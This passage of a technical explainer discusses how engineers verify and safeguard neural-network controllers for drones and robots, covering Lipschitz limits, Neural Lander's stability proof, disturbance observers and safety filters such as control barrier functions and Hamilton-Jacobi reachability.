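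Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks*, found and repaired gaps in this proof. For example, Katz and colleagues had not shown that the input to be checked can always be written in a reasonable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange also proved that the problem is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as any NP-complete problem, even for networks with one hidden layer and one output. It becomes tractable if the number of ReLU neurons has a fixed limit.

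Computing L̂ exactly runs into the same difficulty. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) reviews earlier proofs that finding a network's Lipschitz constant is NP-hard with two layers of weights, and that with three layers even approximating it to within a constant factor is NP-hard. Engineers can quickly compute an upper bound by multiplying together the greatest amount by which each layer can stretch its input. That bound may be far too high. The function

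max(0, x) − max(0, −x)

is a two-neuron network that simply outputs x, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. The product of its two layers is 2. Ten such networks in a row still output x, but the product is now 1,024.

NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases, and practical ones are often easier. Katz and colleagues tested their program on 45 networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, each with 300 ReLU neurons. For one property, the program found proofs for 41 networks in about 110 hours of computing and ran out of time on the other four. In another test, it found an input for which a network contradicted the table of advice it was supposed to reproduce. The program needed far fewer than 300 nested guesses about which neurons were active, because each guess determined whether many other neurons were active.

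Later verification tools can handle larger networks. The policies of the racing drones Swift and MonoRace have only 256 and 192 hidden neurons, so their size doesn't rule out checking them. However, to prove something about a whole flight rather than a single command, an engineer would have to combine the network with a model of the drone and follow both through hundreds of steps.

### A policy that leaves its own data

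An error bound from recordings holds only near the recorded states. The policy determines which states the robot visits, so a new policy can take the robot away from the data that justified it. This is a form of *distribution shift*, a difference between the conditions in which the data were gathered and those in which the robot operates.

Suppose again that the drone's recordings stop at 0.75 m. If the engineer trusts a model fitted to them and lets the drone wait until 0.67 m to brake, the drone does all its braking below the lowest recording. Optimising a policy against a learned model can make this worse, because the optimiser tends to select manoeuvres that score well in the model, including those that score well only because the model is wrong.

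Small errors can have the same effect without any change of plan. Suppose a policy has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a mistake at each step. If the robot recovers at once, it takes 0.1 wrong steps on average in a run of 1,000. If the first mistake takes it into unfamiliar states, where every later command is wrong too, the average is about 48. For a small error rate ε and a run of T steps, the expected number of wrong steps is εT if the robot recovers at once and about εT²/2 if it never does.

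In *Neural-ESO*, Zhang, Suganda and colleagues (2026) measured how a learned model performs on an unfamiliar task, using a real drone. They trained a network to predict disturbances to the drone's motion during slow landings over flat ground, and added its predictions to a conventional controller. They then tested it on fast figure-of-eight flights near the ground, where the air is more turbulent. They also tested an *observer*, which infers the disturbance from the difference between the expected and measured motion.

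| Controller | Height error, normal landing | Height error, fast flight near the ground |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 10.95 cm | 4.08 cm |
| With network | 2.49 cm | 5.47 cm |
| With observer | 1.84 cm | 1.91 cm |
| With both | 0.37 cm | 4.09 cm |
| With both, network retrained on the fast flights | not tested | 0.89 cm |

In the fast flights, the network made the conventional controller worse and more than doubled the error of the controller with the observer. The observer kept the drone stable enough to collect 30 seconds of data from the new flights, and retraining the network on that data reversed the harm. The experiment covers five landings per controller and five laps of the figure of eight, which is too few to reveal much about rare failures.

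### Rare events

When engineers can't prove that a robot is safe, they can test it, but showing a very low failure rate takes a very large number of trials. If a robot fails each trial independently with probability p, the chance that it completes n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls below 5 percent once p exceeds about 3/n, so after n trials without a failure, an engineer can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3/n. Showing that the rate is at most 10⁻⁸ therefore requires about 3 × 10⁸ trials without a failure, which would take one robot about 95 years at 10 seconds per trial. A thousand robots could finish in five weeks, but they would have to start again after every change to the policy.

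The figure of 10⁻⁸ comes from *Limits of Probabilistic Safety Guarantees when Considering Human Uncertainty*, in which Cheng, Murray and Burdick (2021) surveyed methods that learn how people move and then keep a robot or car clear of them with probability 1 − δ. The lowest δ they found in use was 0.001, and for several kinds of model it was 0.01 or 0.05. If δ is 0.001 for every 10 seconds of driving, a car could violate its safety condition about once in three hours. Cheng and colleagues put the equivalent figure for human drivers below 10⁻⁷, and therefore argue for 10⁻⁸ or less. Even that allows 3.6 violations per million hours, 3,600 times the rate of one in a billion flight hours that commercial aviation uses for catastrophic failures. The comparison is rough, because not every violation leads to a crash.

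Cheng and colleagues then tested whether learned models can support such small probabilities, using the highD dataset of car movements filmed by drones on German motorways. Each model had to produce a region around a car's predicted path that the car would leave with probability δ. They made the task easier than it would be in practice. They trained each model only on situations that closely resembled the test cases, gave it the driver's target lane, and required its predictions to hold only for the two seconds before the next replanning.

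A model based on the bell curve was adequate when δ was at least 0.01 and highly inaccurate below that. Combining up to four bell curves did not help. Because drivers occasionally swerve, the region for a δ of about 10⁻⁷ also extended into the neighbouring lanes, leaving little room for other cars to drive alongside.

*Quantile regression*, which draws the region directly from the data without assuming a bell curve, did better when δ was above 0.1 but got worse quickly as δ fell. The smallest δ it could predict reliably was inversely proportional to the amount of data. If this trend held down to 10⁻⁸, the method would need trillions of kilometres of recorded driving, while all the cars and trucks in the United States drove about 5 trillion kilometres in 2018. This is only a rough estimate because it extrapolates over several orders of magnitude.

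A simple model can be wrong in a way that no amount of data corrects. In a test with artificial data that did not follow a bell curve, violations were about ten times as frequent as the fitted bell curve predicted, and additional training data made no difference.

Richer models have their own cost, for which Cheng and colleagues cite a lower bound from learning theory. To guarantee an error probability of at most δ, the number of samples must grow at least in proportion to

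(1/δ) ln(1/δ) + V/δ.

V is the *VC dimension*, a measure of expressiveness. It is the largest number of points that a class of models can divide into two groups in every possible way. When V is large, doubling it roughly doubles the data needed. The bound applies to methods that must work for any distribution of data, so a designer who knows more about the distribution may need less data.

Redundancy can achieve very low failure rates with less reliable parts. If two sensors each fail with probability 10⁻⁴ and fail independently, both fail with probability 10⁻⁸. Cheng and colleagues consider independence a fair assumption for sensors but not for predictions of human behaviour. Two models that learned from the same drivers are likely to fail to predict the same swerve.

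One proposal is to replace some of the statistics with rules that road users are assumed to obey. For example, a driver who has signalled that they will let another car merge may not speed up and hit it. *Assuring Safety under Uncertainty in Learning-Based Control Systems* (Cheng, 2021) developed this into a planning method in which the duties of other drivers are loose and partly learned from data. The guarantee then no longer requires the probability of a rare manoeuvre, but it depends on other drivers keeping to the rules.

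### Is the trade-off a law?

More expressive models don't always lead to weaker guarantees. A proof has to allow for the whole difference between the model and reality, some of which may come from the model being too simple. Suppose the push on the drone is 2 m/s² at a height of 1 m and falls steadily to zero at the ground. If a model can express only a constant, its best prediction is 1 m/s², with an error of up to 1 m/s². The proof must then allow for a push of 2 m/s² at every height, so the drone has to brake at 1.0 m.

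A model that takes height as an input can represent the slope. If its error is at most 0.1 m/s², the drone has at least 3.9 − 2h of braking at height h. Braking from a height H must remove v²/2 = 2 over the whole distance, so

3.9H − H² = 2, which gives H ≈ 0.61 m.

The richer model lets the drone brake 0.39 m later, and the guarantee is just as strong if the engineer can justify the figure of 0.1.

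A less expressive network isn't always easier to check, either. *Input-convex* networks can represent only bowl-shaped functions, which makes it easy to find their lowest output. Yet Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana (2026) proved in *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify* that deciding whether the Lipschitz constant of such a network reaches a given value is NP-complete, even with one hidden layer. Their result applies when the distance between two inputs is measured in a straight line. If the distance is instead the sum of the absolute changes in each coordinate, *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* shows that the constant can be computed efficiently.

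Zhang and colleagues tested the trade-off by limiting the Lipschitz constant of their network during training, with a method called spectral normalization. They tested the controller that includes both the network and the observer, first in normal landings and then beside a slope that was not in the training data. The table gives the mean height error and its standard deviation.

| Lipschitz limit | Normal landing | Landing beside a slope |
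|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.73 ± 2.42 cm | 1.69 ± 2.01 cm |
| 0.5 | 0.71 ± 0.11 cm | 0.63 ± 0.12 cm |
| 1.0 | 0.37 ± 0.12 cm | 1.53 ± 2.07 cm |
| 2.0 | 1.43 ± 2.11 cm | 2.59 ± 2.49 cm |

The error was lowest at an intermediate limit in both cases, and the best limit was tighter in the unfamiliar landing. The network couldn't fit the disturbance when the limit was too tight, and it overreacted to noise and extrapolated badly when the limit was too loose. Several of the standard deviations are about 2 cm, so the exact ranking is uncertain.

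The tightest limit on the network's Lipschitz constant looks best in the stability proof. The proof bounds how fast the network's error can change by adding the true disturbance's greatest rate of change to a term proportional to that constant. This sum doesn't account for the network having learned to follow the disturbance, so it is smallest for a network whose output never changes. In the normal landings, however, the tightest limit gave the largest error. The evidence that the network helps comes from the flights, because the proof only limits the harm the network can do.

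## Can a neural network be restricted so that a stability proof still holds?

Limiting a network's Lipschitz constant can restrain its predictions in unfamiliar states. When the network is part of a controller, the limit can also supply a step that the controller's stability proof needs. *Neural Lander* (Shi, Shi and colleagues, 2018) used the limit this way in a controller that lands a drone, and several later controllers build on its design.

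### The force near the ground

In the examples so far, the air pushed a descending drone down. Very close to the ground, the main effect is usually the opposite, because the air beneath the rotors adds lift. A controller that ignores this *ground effect* can leave the drone floating just above the floor.

Shi and colleagues write the drone's motion as

m dv/dt = mg + fᵤ + fₐ,

where m is the mass, v the velocity and g gravity. The nominal model predicts the thrust fᵤ from the rotor speeds, and the residual force fₐ is everything that model leaves out. Because they had measured the rotors' thrust on a test bench, they could calculate fₐ at any moment of a recorded flight from the drone's acceleration.

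The training data came from one continuous flight of about 350 seconds. For the first 250 seconds, an expert pilot flew the drone at heights from 0.05 to 1.5 m to capture the ground effect. For the rest, the pilot moved it randomly in all directions to capture effects such as drag. A ReLU network with four hidden layers learned to predict the three components of fₐ from twelve numbers that describe the drone's height, velocity, attitude and motor commands.

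### Spectral normalization

Each layer of the network multiplies its input by a matrix W of weights. W stretches inputs by different factors in different directions, and the largest of these factors is its largest *singular value*, σ(W). Multiplying the largest singular values of all the layers gives the upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant described in the previous section.

*Spectral normalization* sets this product in advance. During training, the program replaces each of the n matrices with

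W̄ = γ^(1/n) × W/σ(W),

so that each has a largest singular value of γ^(1/n) and the network's Lipschitz constant is at most γ. With five matrices and γ = 32, each may stretch its input by a factor of 2 at most, and 2⁵ = 32.

The limit holds whatever the network has learned, but the division also shrinks directions that were not too steep. If a matrix stretches one direction by 3 and another by 0.3, dividing by 3 leaves factors of 1 and 0.1. *Revisiting GAN with Bayes-Optimal Discrimination* (2025) points out that programs usually divide by an estimate of σ(W). The standard estimation method approaches the true value from below, so the finished network may be slightly steeper than γ allows. An engineer who needs the limit for a proof can calculate the singular values accurately after training.

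### A command that depends on itself

Neural Lander's controller works out the total force that the drone needs, subtracts the network's prediction f̂ of the residual force, and asks the rotors for the rest. However, the residual force depends on how fast the rotors turn, so the command u appears on both sides of its own equation. In simplified form,

u = B⁻¹(F − f̂(x, u)),

where F is the force needed, x the state, and B converts motor commands into forces.

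The controller solves this equation by *fixed-point iteration*. It puts the previous command into the right-hand side and uses the result as the next command. Suppose the drone needs 15 N and the network predicts 0.2 N of extra lift for every newton of thrust. The correct thrust u satisfies u = 15 − 0.2u, which gives 12.5 N. Starting from 15 N, the controller calculates 12, 12.6, 12.48 and 12.504 N, and each step removes four fifths of the remaining error. If the network predicted 1.2 N of extra lift per newton of thrust, the error would grow by a fifth at each step, and the commands would swing further and further to either side of the correct thrust.

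Shi and colleagues prove that the iteration converges to a single answer, for a fixed state, if

σ(B⁻¹) × L < 1,

where L is the Lipschitz constant of the network's prediction with respect to the command. Spectral normalization lets the designer satisfy this condition by choosing γ. An unrestricted network might violate it, and computing its exact Lipschitz constant to find out is NP-hard.

### The stability proof

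The state changes while the controller iterates, so the command always lags slightly behind the correct one. The proof has to show that this lag and the network's errors cannot drive the drone far from its path.

Let p̃ be the difference between the drone's position and its desired position, and define

s = dp̃/dt + Λp̃.

The matrix Λ sets how quickly the drone should return to its path. If s is zero, the position error decays exponentially. The controller therefore pushes s toward zero with a force −Ks, where K is another matrix that the designer chooses. The smallest eigenvalue of each matrix, written λ(Λ) or λ(K), is the strength of its weakest correction in any direction.

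Shi and colleagues make three assumptions:

- The desired path has bounded position, velocity and acceleration.
- The command changes by at most ρ‖s‖ from one step to the next, where ρ is a small constant.
- The network's prediction of the residual force is never wrong by more than ε.

They then take V = ½m‖s‖² as a Lyapunov function. The lag in the command changes the network's prediction by at most Lρ‖s‖, so

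dV/dt ≤ −(λ(K) − Lρ)‖s‖² + ε‖s‖.

V falls whenever ‖s‖ is greater than ε/(λ(K) − Lρ), provided that λ(K) is greater than Lρ. The position error therefore shrinks exponentially until it is no larger than

ε / (λ(Λ)(λ(K) − Lρ)).

This distance is the radius of the *error ball*, the region around the desired position in which the drone must eventually stay.

Suppose ε = 0.5 N, λ(Λ) = 2 per second and λ(K) = 5 N per m/s. If Lρ = 1, the radius is 0.5/(2 × 4) = 0.0625 m. If a steeper network raises Lρ to 4.5, the radius grows to 0.5/(2 × 0.5) = 0.5 m, even though the network's predictions are just as accurate. The drone also returns to its path more slowly, and for one with the same mass as the drone Shi and colleagues flew (1.47 kg), the guaranteed time for s to halve grows from about a quarter of a second to two seconds. If Lρ is 5 or more, the proof gives no limit.

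The formula also shows when a network improves the guarantee. Without a network, L is zero and ε is the whole residual force. If that force can reach 2 N, the radius is 2/(2 × 5) = 0.2 m. With a network for which Lρ = 1, the ball is smaller only if the network's largest error is below 1.6 N. A network that is usually accurate but occasionally wrong by 3 N therefore makes the guarantee worse.

The assumption about the command means that the command must stop changing when s reaches zero, even if the desired path requires a change in thrust. Shi and colleagues justify the assumption by arguing that the motors and the attitude controller react much faster than the position controller, but this argument supports only a small fixed limit on the change, not one that shrinks with s. The proof is easily repaired by assuming instead that the command changes by at most c. The same proof then works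 with ε + Lc in place of ε and no Lρ in the denominator.

The error ball also says only where the drone ends up, not what it may hit on the way.

### What the flights showed

Shi and colleagues compared Neural Lander with the same controller without the network. They told the drone to rise to 1 m and come back down, and averaged the results of ten flights for each controller. The baseline left the drone about 0.13 m above its target, while Neural Lander brought it smoothly to the ground. Neural Lander also reduced sideways drift by as much as 90 percent.

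In a harder test, the drone followed an ellipse that passed low over a table and beyond its edge, where the ground effect disappears abruptly. The team recorded new flights near the table and trained a new network that also received the drone's horizontal position. The height error fell from 0.153 m to 0.027 m.

They also tested how expressive the learned model had to be. A model that could predict only a constant force caused a large error during take-off. A linear model reduced the height error but still couldn't land the drone. The ground effect was too complicated for either model, so in this case a more expressive one made a practical difference.

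Without spectral normalization, the network sometimes produced unexpected commands that led to a crash, though Shi and colleagues don't say how often. The crashes are a good reason to limit the network's slope, but they don't show that any particular limit is enough. The flights also don't test the size of the error ball, because the team gives no values of ε, L or ρ for the real drone.

### The bounded learning error

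Everything in the proof scales with ε, but Shi and colleagues do not prove a value for it. They instead cite evidence that neural networks predict well on new data from almost the same distribution as their training data. El Mabsout calls this the strongest of the three assumptions, because it requires the network to be accurate at points it has never seen.

The error between recordings depends on the Lipschitz constants of both the network and the true force, as the previous section explained, and spectral normalization controls only the network's. Neural Lander's training flight included vertical speeds up to 1 m/s. Suppose the error at the recorded speeds is at most 0.1 N, and both the network and the true force can change by 1 N per m/s. At a descent of 2 m/s, the nearest recording is at least 1 m/s away, and the error could reach 0.1 + (1 + 1) × 1 = 2.1 N. In the example above, with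 Lρ = 1, the radius of the error ball would grow from 0.0625 m to 0.26 m. With twelve inputs, most possible states are far from any recording in at least one of them.

The proof also uses ε only for states and commands inside a fixed region, so a designer would have to show separately that the drone never leaves it, for instance by keeping the desired path far enough from the region's edge.

*Robust Regression for Safe Exploration in Control* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2019), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, derives a bound on the learning error instead of assuming one. This worst-case bound also grows with the distance from the data, and it still requires the Lipschitz constant of the true force. The method starts with slow landings. After each one, it retrains the model and chooses the fastest landing whose worst-case touchdown speed is below 1 m/s.

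The bound was too hard to evaluate in practice, so the program instead used a multiple of the standard deviation that the model predicted. The multiple was 1 for the landings, and an error that follows a bell curve exceeds one standard deviation about a third of the time. The program landed the drone safely and faster than versions based on Gaussian processes, but only in simulation. The simulated ground effect was a neural network trained on the Neural Lander flights.

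*Neural-Swarm2* (Shi, Hönig and colleagues, 2020) again assumed a bounded learning error, for up to 16 drones that flew as little as 24 cm above one another. Its controller adds up past errors and corrects for the total, and its error ball is proportional to how fast the learning error changes rather than to its size. A network that is wrong by a constant amount therefore causes no lasting error in position.

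### What the Lipschitz limit costs

Limiting every layer seems to remove much of a network's representational power. *Sorting out Lipschitz function approximation* (2018) proves that a ReLU network whose matrices all have singular values of at most 1 cannot represent the absolute value |x| exactly, although the slope of |x| is never steeper than 1. The network must switch some neurons off to bend its output. This reduces the slope, and the limit prevents later layers from restoring it.

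The loss can be made as small as desired. Goujon (2026), in *Universality of certifiably 1-Lipschitz ReLU networks*, proved that these restricted networks can approximate any function with a Lipschitz constant of 1, to any accuracy, on a closed and bounded set. The proof builds a network that moves each input to its output in J small steps and keeps a fraction

cos(π/2J)ᴶ

of the correct output. Ten steps keep 88 percent and a hundred keep about 99 percent. Each step needs many layers of its own, so the network may have to be extremely deep. Goujon notes that the result says nothing about how well such networks can be trained.

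Experiments suggest that the main drawback of spectral normalization is that it makes policies harder to train. *On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks* (Barbara, Wang and Manchester, 2024) compared several kinds of restricted layer in policies that play the video game Pong. Policies with spectral normalization never learned to win when the Lipschitz limit was 20 or less, while policies made of *Sandwich layers* could still win with a limit of 10. A Sandwich layer places a matrix on each side of the neurons and restricts the two together, so one matrix may stretch its input as long as the whole layer does not.

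The same researchers trained policies to swing a pendulum upright. The unrestricted policy learned the best-known solution, which switches abruptly between full torque in one direction and full torque in the other. A policy with Sandwich layers and a limit of 4 switched more gradually and earned almost the same reward (−157 against −153). When the researchers delayed the measurements by a tenth of a second, only the restricted policy could still hold the pendulum up. A tighter limit of 3 harmed performance.

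A Lipschitz limit can also make a proof easier to check. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami, 2026) trains a controller and a Lyapunov function together, both as networks with such a limit. The limit makes it possible to bound how sharply the slope of the Lyapunov function can change, which makes verifying the function much faster. In principle, a Lipschitz limit barely restricts the choice of Lyapunov function, because multiplying the function by a small positive number makes it less steep without changing the stability guarantee.

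A Lipschitz limit on a policy does not by itself prove stability. For example, a policy that always commands zero torque has a Lipschitz constant of zero, but it does not keep an inverted pendulum from falling over.

### Short equations and energy laws

Another option is to give up the general-purpose network and learn a model whose form is easier to analyse. *Sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics*, or SINDy, searches for a short equation. The designer lists candidate terms θ₁, θ₂ and so on, such as speed, speed squared and the sine of an angle, and the program chooses weights ξ that minimise

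Σᵢ (yᵢ − Σⱼ ξⱼθⱼ(xᵢ))² + α Σⱼ |ξⱼ|,

where yᵢ is the measured rate of change in state xᵢ. The second sum penalises every weight that is not zero, so the program drops terms that contribute little. El Mabsout explains that the method relies on the hypothesis that simple laws govern the main behaviour of most physical systems. When this is true, the equations tend to predict well on new data and engineers can read them and analyse them with standard tools.

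The method can find only what its list of terms can express. A standard formula for the ground effect multiplies a rotor's thrust by

1 / (1 − μ(D/8z)²),

where D is the rotor's diameter, z its height, and μ a number that must be tuned for a drone with several rotors. SINDy adjusts only the weights in front of its terms, so it cannot tune a number inside a fraction. The designer would have to list a separate term for each plausible μ. Terms that look alike in the data also cause trouble. For angles below 0.1 radians, x and sin x differ by less than 0.2 percent, but at 2 radians the first is more than twice the second. El Mabsout adds that the method does not scale to very large states such as images. A short equation also still needs an error bound.

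Networks can also have a law of physics built into them. A *Hamiltonian* network learns the energy H of a machine as a function of its position q and momentum p, and derives the motion from

dq/dt = ∂H/∂p and dp/dt = −∂H/∂q − d ∂H/∂p,

where d ≥ 0 represents friction. The chain rule then gives

dH/dt = −d(∂H/∂p)² ≤ 0

for any weights, so the model can never create energy from nothing. This makes H a natural candidate for a Lyapunov function. It proves that the modelled machine settles at a target only if H is lowest there, which the structure does not ensure. The restriction also excludes real effects. Motors and gusts both add energy to a drone, so the designer has to model them separately, and the learned energy may differ from the true one.

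### Controllers that are stable for any weights

It is also possible to arrange a controller so that no choice of weights can destabilise the modelled robot. Control engineers call one such arrangement the *Youla parameterisation*. Suppose the robot is already stable and follows

xₖ₊₁ = 0.5xₖ + uₖ + wₖ,

where wₖ is a disturbance. The controller knows the model, so after each step it can calculate wₖ by subtracting the predicted state from the measured one. It then feeds this disturbance, and not the state, into a network that chooses the next command. The robot's behaviour has no influence on the disturbance, so the network's output cannot feed back into its input. If the disturbance never exceeds 0.1 and the network multiplies it by at most 10, the command never exceeds 1. From a start at zero, the state never exceeds (1 + 0.1)/(1 − 0.5) = 2.2.

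Training can therefore change the weights freely, as long as the network's output stays bounded for bounded inputs. If the robot is unstable on its own, the designer must first add a conventional controller that stabilises it.

The guarantee holds for all weights only if the model is accurate. If the model is uncertain, the network's Lipschitz constant must be limited. Suppose the motors are 20 percent stronger than the model assumes. The calculated disturbance is then wₖ + 0.2uₖ, so the network's output feeds back into its input. A network that multiplies its input by 10 now scales each command by 0.2 × 10 = 2 at the next step, and the robot becomes unstable. With a Lipschitz constant below 5, this factor is below 1 and the robot stays stable.

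### A network backed by an observer

Neural-ESO, which Zhang and colleagues tested on fast flights near the ground, uses a network to predict the disturbance and an observer to estimate whatever the network misses. The controller cancels the sum of the two, and the design does not require the network's error to be small. Zhang and colleagues trained the network on the observer's estimates from earlier flights, so they did not need noisy acceleration measurements.

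The observer follows a changing disturbance with a delay. If the part of the disturbance that the network doesn't predict grows at a steady rate r, the equations of Neural-ESO's observer give a lasting error of 3r/ω, where ω measures how fast the observer reacts. With ω = 10 per second and a disturbance that grows by 2 m/s² every second, the observer alone has a lasting error of 0.6 m/s². If the network correctly predicts three quarters of the growth, the error falls to 0.15 m/s². If the network predicts change at the same rate but in the opposite direction, the error rises to 1.2 m/s². If the network's prediction is off by a constant amount, the observer corrects for it and no lasting error remains.

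The stability proof needs a Lipschitz limit because the drone's tracking error and the observer's error can amplify each other. When the drone strays from its path, the network's inputs change faster, so its output may change faster too. A faster-changing output makes the observer less accurate, which can push the drone further off its path. The proof uses a *small-gain* condition, which requires the controller and the observer to remove errors faster than this loop can amplify them. A lower Lipschitz limit makes the condition easier to meet. If the condition holds, the errors of both the controller and the observer eventually stay within a fixed bound.

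The proof replaces Neural Lander's assumption of a bounded learning error with limits on how fast the command and the true disturbance can change. Zhang and colleagues enforce the first limit in software, but the second is still an assumption about the air. If a drone crosses the edge of a table at 1 m/s and the force on it changes by 2 m/s² within 5 cm, the disturbance changes at 40 m/s² per second. The assumed limit must be at least this high, which makes the guaranteed bound loose for the whole flight.

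In landings beside a slope that was absent from the training data, the observer alone was more accurate than the network alone. Over five landings each, the mean height error was 0.66 cm with the observer and 3.74 cm with the network. The combined controller did worse than the observer alone at a Lipschitz limit of 1.0, but about as well at 0.5. The tighter limit also kept most of the network's benefit in normal landings. However, Zhang and colleagues could tell which limit worked better beside the slope only after testing there.

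The observer mattered more in the fast flights. An earlier design that replaces the observer with a neural network became unstable and could not complete the course. Neural-ESO completed it even before retraining.

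## Can a safety filter protect a robot whose policy is a black box?

The stability proofs in the previous section all depend on some property of the network, such as its Lipschitz constant or its largest error. A *safety filter* doesn't depend on any such property, so the policy can be a network of any size, a program that is still learning, or a person. The filter sits between the policy and the motors, checks each proposed command, and changes any that would endanger the robot.

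Hobbs and colleagues describe a case from May 2016 in which the black-box controller was a person. A student pilot fainted during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and his F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 feet in less than ten seconds. His instructor radioed him three times to recover. The aircraft's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which did not need a model of the pilot, then detected the coming crash, rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

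To prove that a filter works, the designer first finds a set of allowed states and shows that, from every state in it, some available command keeps the robot in the set under any permitted disturbance. The designer then shows that the filter only ever outputs such commands. This makes the set forward invariant, meaning that a robot that starts in it stays in it whatever the policy does, so engineers can retrain or replace the policy without repeating the proof. Hobbs and colleagues add that engineers still need some confidence in the policy itself.

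A safety filter can work with a black-box policy, but the designer still needs a known dynamics model and a bound on its error.

### Switching to a trusted controller

The simplest filter is the *Simplex architecture*, which pairs the policy with a backup controller that engineers can verify. A monitor lets the policy control the robot until the robot is about to leave the states from which the backup can keep it safe, then switches to the backup.

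For the braking drone, the backup is full braking, which needs 1.0 m to stop it from 2 m/s if the downward push can reach 2 m/s². But a monitor set to switch at exactly 1.0 m may act too late, because it checks the state only at intervals. Suppose it checks 50 times a second, and the policy cuts the motors just after a check. In the next 0.02 seconds, gravity and the push add 0.24 m/s to the drone's speed, which raises the stopping distance to 1.25 m. The drone also falls 0.04 m in that time, so the monitor has to switch at 1.29 m. A monitor that also receives the proposed command can calculate its effect and switch later when the command is harmless.

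The proof covers only the states from which this particular backup succeeds, so a clumsy backup makes the filter intervene early. The designer also needs a rule for when to return control to the policy. If the policy regains control as soon as the drone is back above the limit, and then dives again, control will switch back and forth many times a second.

### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function h is positive inside the safe set and zero on its boundary. The filter requires

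dh/dt ≥ −γh,

where the *gain* γ is a positive number that the designer chooses. The robot may approach the boundary, but ever more slowly as it gets closer. If h falls at exactly the permitted rate, it shrinks by the same fraction in every interval of equal length and never reaches zero.

Take a robot at a distance x from a wall. Its velocity is u + d, where u is the command and d a disturbance with |d| ≤ D. Let h = x and γ = 2. The filter must then ensure that u + d ≥ −2x for every possible d. The worst case is d = −D, so the command must satisfy

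u ≥ D − 2x.

At x = 0.5 m and D = 0.3 m/s, the filter allows u ≥ −0.7 m/s, so it changes a request of −1.5 m/s to −0.7 m/s and leaves a request of −0.5 m/s unchanged. With D = 0.1 m/s, it allows u ≥ −0.9 m/s.

If the policy keeps driving at the wall and there is no actual disturbance, the robot stops where D − 2x = 0, which is 0.15 m from the wall for D = 0.3 and 0.05 m for D = 0.1. The tighter limit lets the robot work 0.1 m closer, and engineers can derive such a limit from a Gaussian process or conformal prediction. But if the limit is too low, the robot may hit the wall. With D = 0.3 and a steady disturbance of −0.5, the formula would bring the robot to rest 0.1 m beyond the wall's surface.

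Most robots have several commands, and their motion follows dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u. The filter then looks for the command u′ closest to the proposed command u:

minimise ½‖u′ − u‖² subject to ∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u′) + γh(x) ≥ 0.

This is a *quadratic program*, a type of problem that standard software solves fast enough to run at every control step. If the proposed command already satisfies the constraint, the solution is u′ = u.

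The difficult part is finding h. For the braking drone, height alone will not do, because thrust acts on it only through the speed and so does not appear in dh/dt. Subtracting the worst-case stopping distance solves this:

h = z − v²/4,

where z is the height and v the downward speed. The condition then requires a braking of at least 4 − 2γh/v. At 2 m/s and with γ = 2, the filter begins to require braking at a height of 3 m, asks for 2 m/s² at 2 m, and for the full 4 m/s² at 1 m. With γ = 10, it requires nothing until 1.4 m and then brakes much more abruptly. A low gain therefore makes the filter intervene more often but more gently.

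There is no general method for constructing such a function for complicated machines. Shirwatkar and colleagues consider this exceptionally hard for legged robots, whose feet repeatedly make and break contact with the ground.

### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

*Hamilton-Jacobi reachability* computes the safe set directly by treating safety as a game between the controller and the disturbance. Let l(x) be the safety margin in state x, such as the robot's height above the ground. The *value function* V(x) is the lowest margin the robot will reach from x when the controller maximizes that lowest margin and the disturbance minimizes it. If V(x) is zero or more, the controller can keep the robot safe indefinitely.

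During a descent, the drone's value function is V = z − v²/4, the same function used as the barrier above. At a height of 1.5 m and a speed of 2 m/s, V = 0.5, so full braking will keep the drone at least 0.5 m above the ground under any permitted push.

Few robots have such a formula. For the rest, a computer covers the state space with a grid, sets V equal to l at every grid point, and then works backwards in time. At each round it replaces V(x) with

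min{ l(x), max over u of min over d of V(x⁺) },

where x⁺ is the state a short time after x. It repeats this until the numbers stop changing. In continuous time, the same rule becomes a partial differential equation, the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation.

The filter accepts any command while V is positive. When V reaches zero, it applies the command that raises V fastest against the worst disturbance. The set V ≥ 0 is the largest in which any controller can keep the robot despite the assumed disturbance, so no filter with the same guarantee can intervene later. Computing V requires a grid, which is infeasible for a full quadrotor model. Shirwatkar and colleagues add that a change in the scene, such as a new obstacle, requires recomputing V.

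### A drone that checks its model in flight

The value function can be trusted only if the disturbance stays within its assumed limit. In *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (2017), Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues built a filter that tests this limit during flight. They considered only a drone's height and vertical speed, which kept the grid small, and required the drone to stay between the floor and a ceiling at 2.8 m.

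In their first experiment, they fixed the limit at ±1.5 m/s² and started the policy with all its weights at zero, so the drone went into free fall. The filter commanded full thrust at the edge of the safe set and stopped the drone just above the floor. Control then passed back and forth between the filter and the policy at that edge for some time. After about 40 seconds the drone climbed under the policy's control, and after 60 seconds it roughly followed a target that alternated between 1.5 m and 0.1 m, and it never crashed.

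In the second experiment, the filter used a Gaussian process to estimate the limit from flight data instead of using a fixed one. At each state, the limit covered 95 percent of the estimated probability. As new measurements arrived, the filter recalculated how much of the probability still lay within the limit and overrode the policy if that share fell below a threshold.

Suppose the estimate is a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s², so the limit is ±0.98 m/s². New measurements move the centre to 0.7. Only about 71 percent of the curve now lies within the limit, so with a threshold of 80 percent, the drone would retreat. In the real flight, the first 10 seconds of data gave too narrow a limit and too large a safe set. The measured disturbances soon came close to the limit, and the filter repeatedly kept the drone away from the ground. After a new estimate from 20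 seconds of data, the drone resumed its task with a safe set larger than the original.

In the third experiment, Fisac and colleagues introduced an unexpected disturbance by switching on a floor fan, angled so that its effect grew as the drone descended. Without the check, the drone struck the ground repeatedly, even though its filter allowed for a disturbance of up to ±2 m/s². With the check, it detected the mismatch and stayed above the affected region. They show one flight of each kind, so the result shows that the check can work, but not how reliably.

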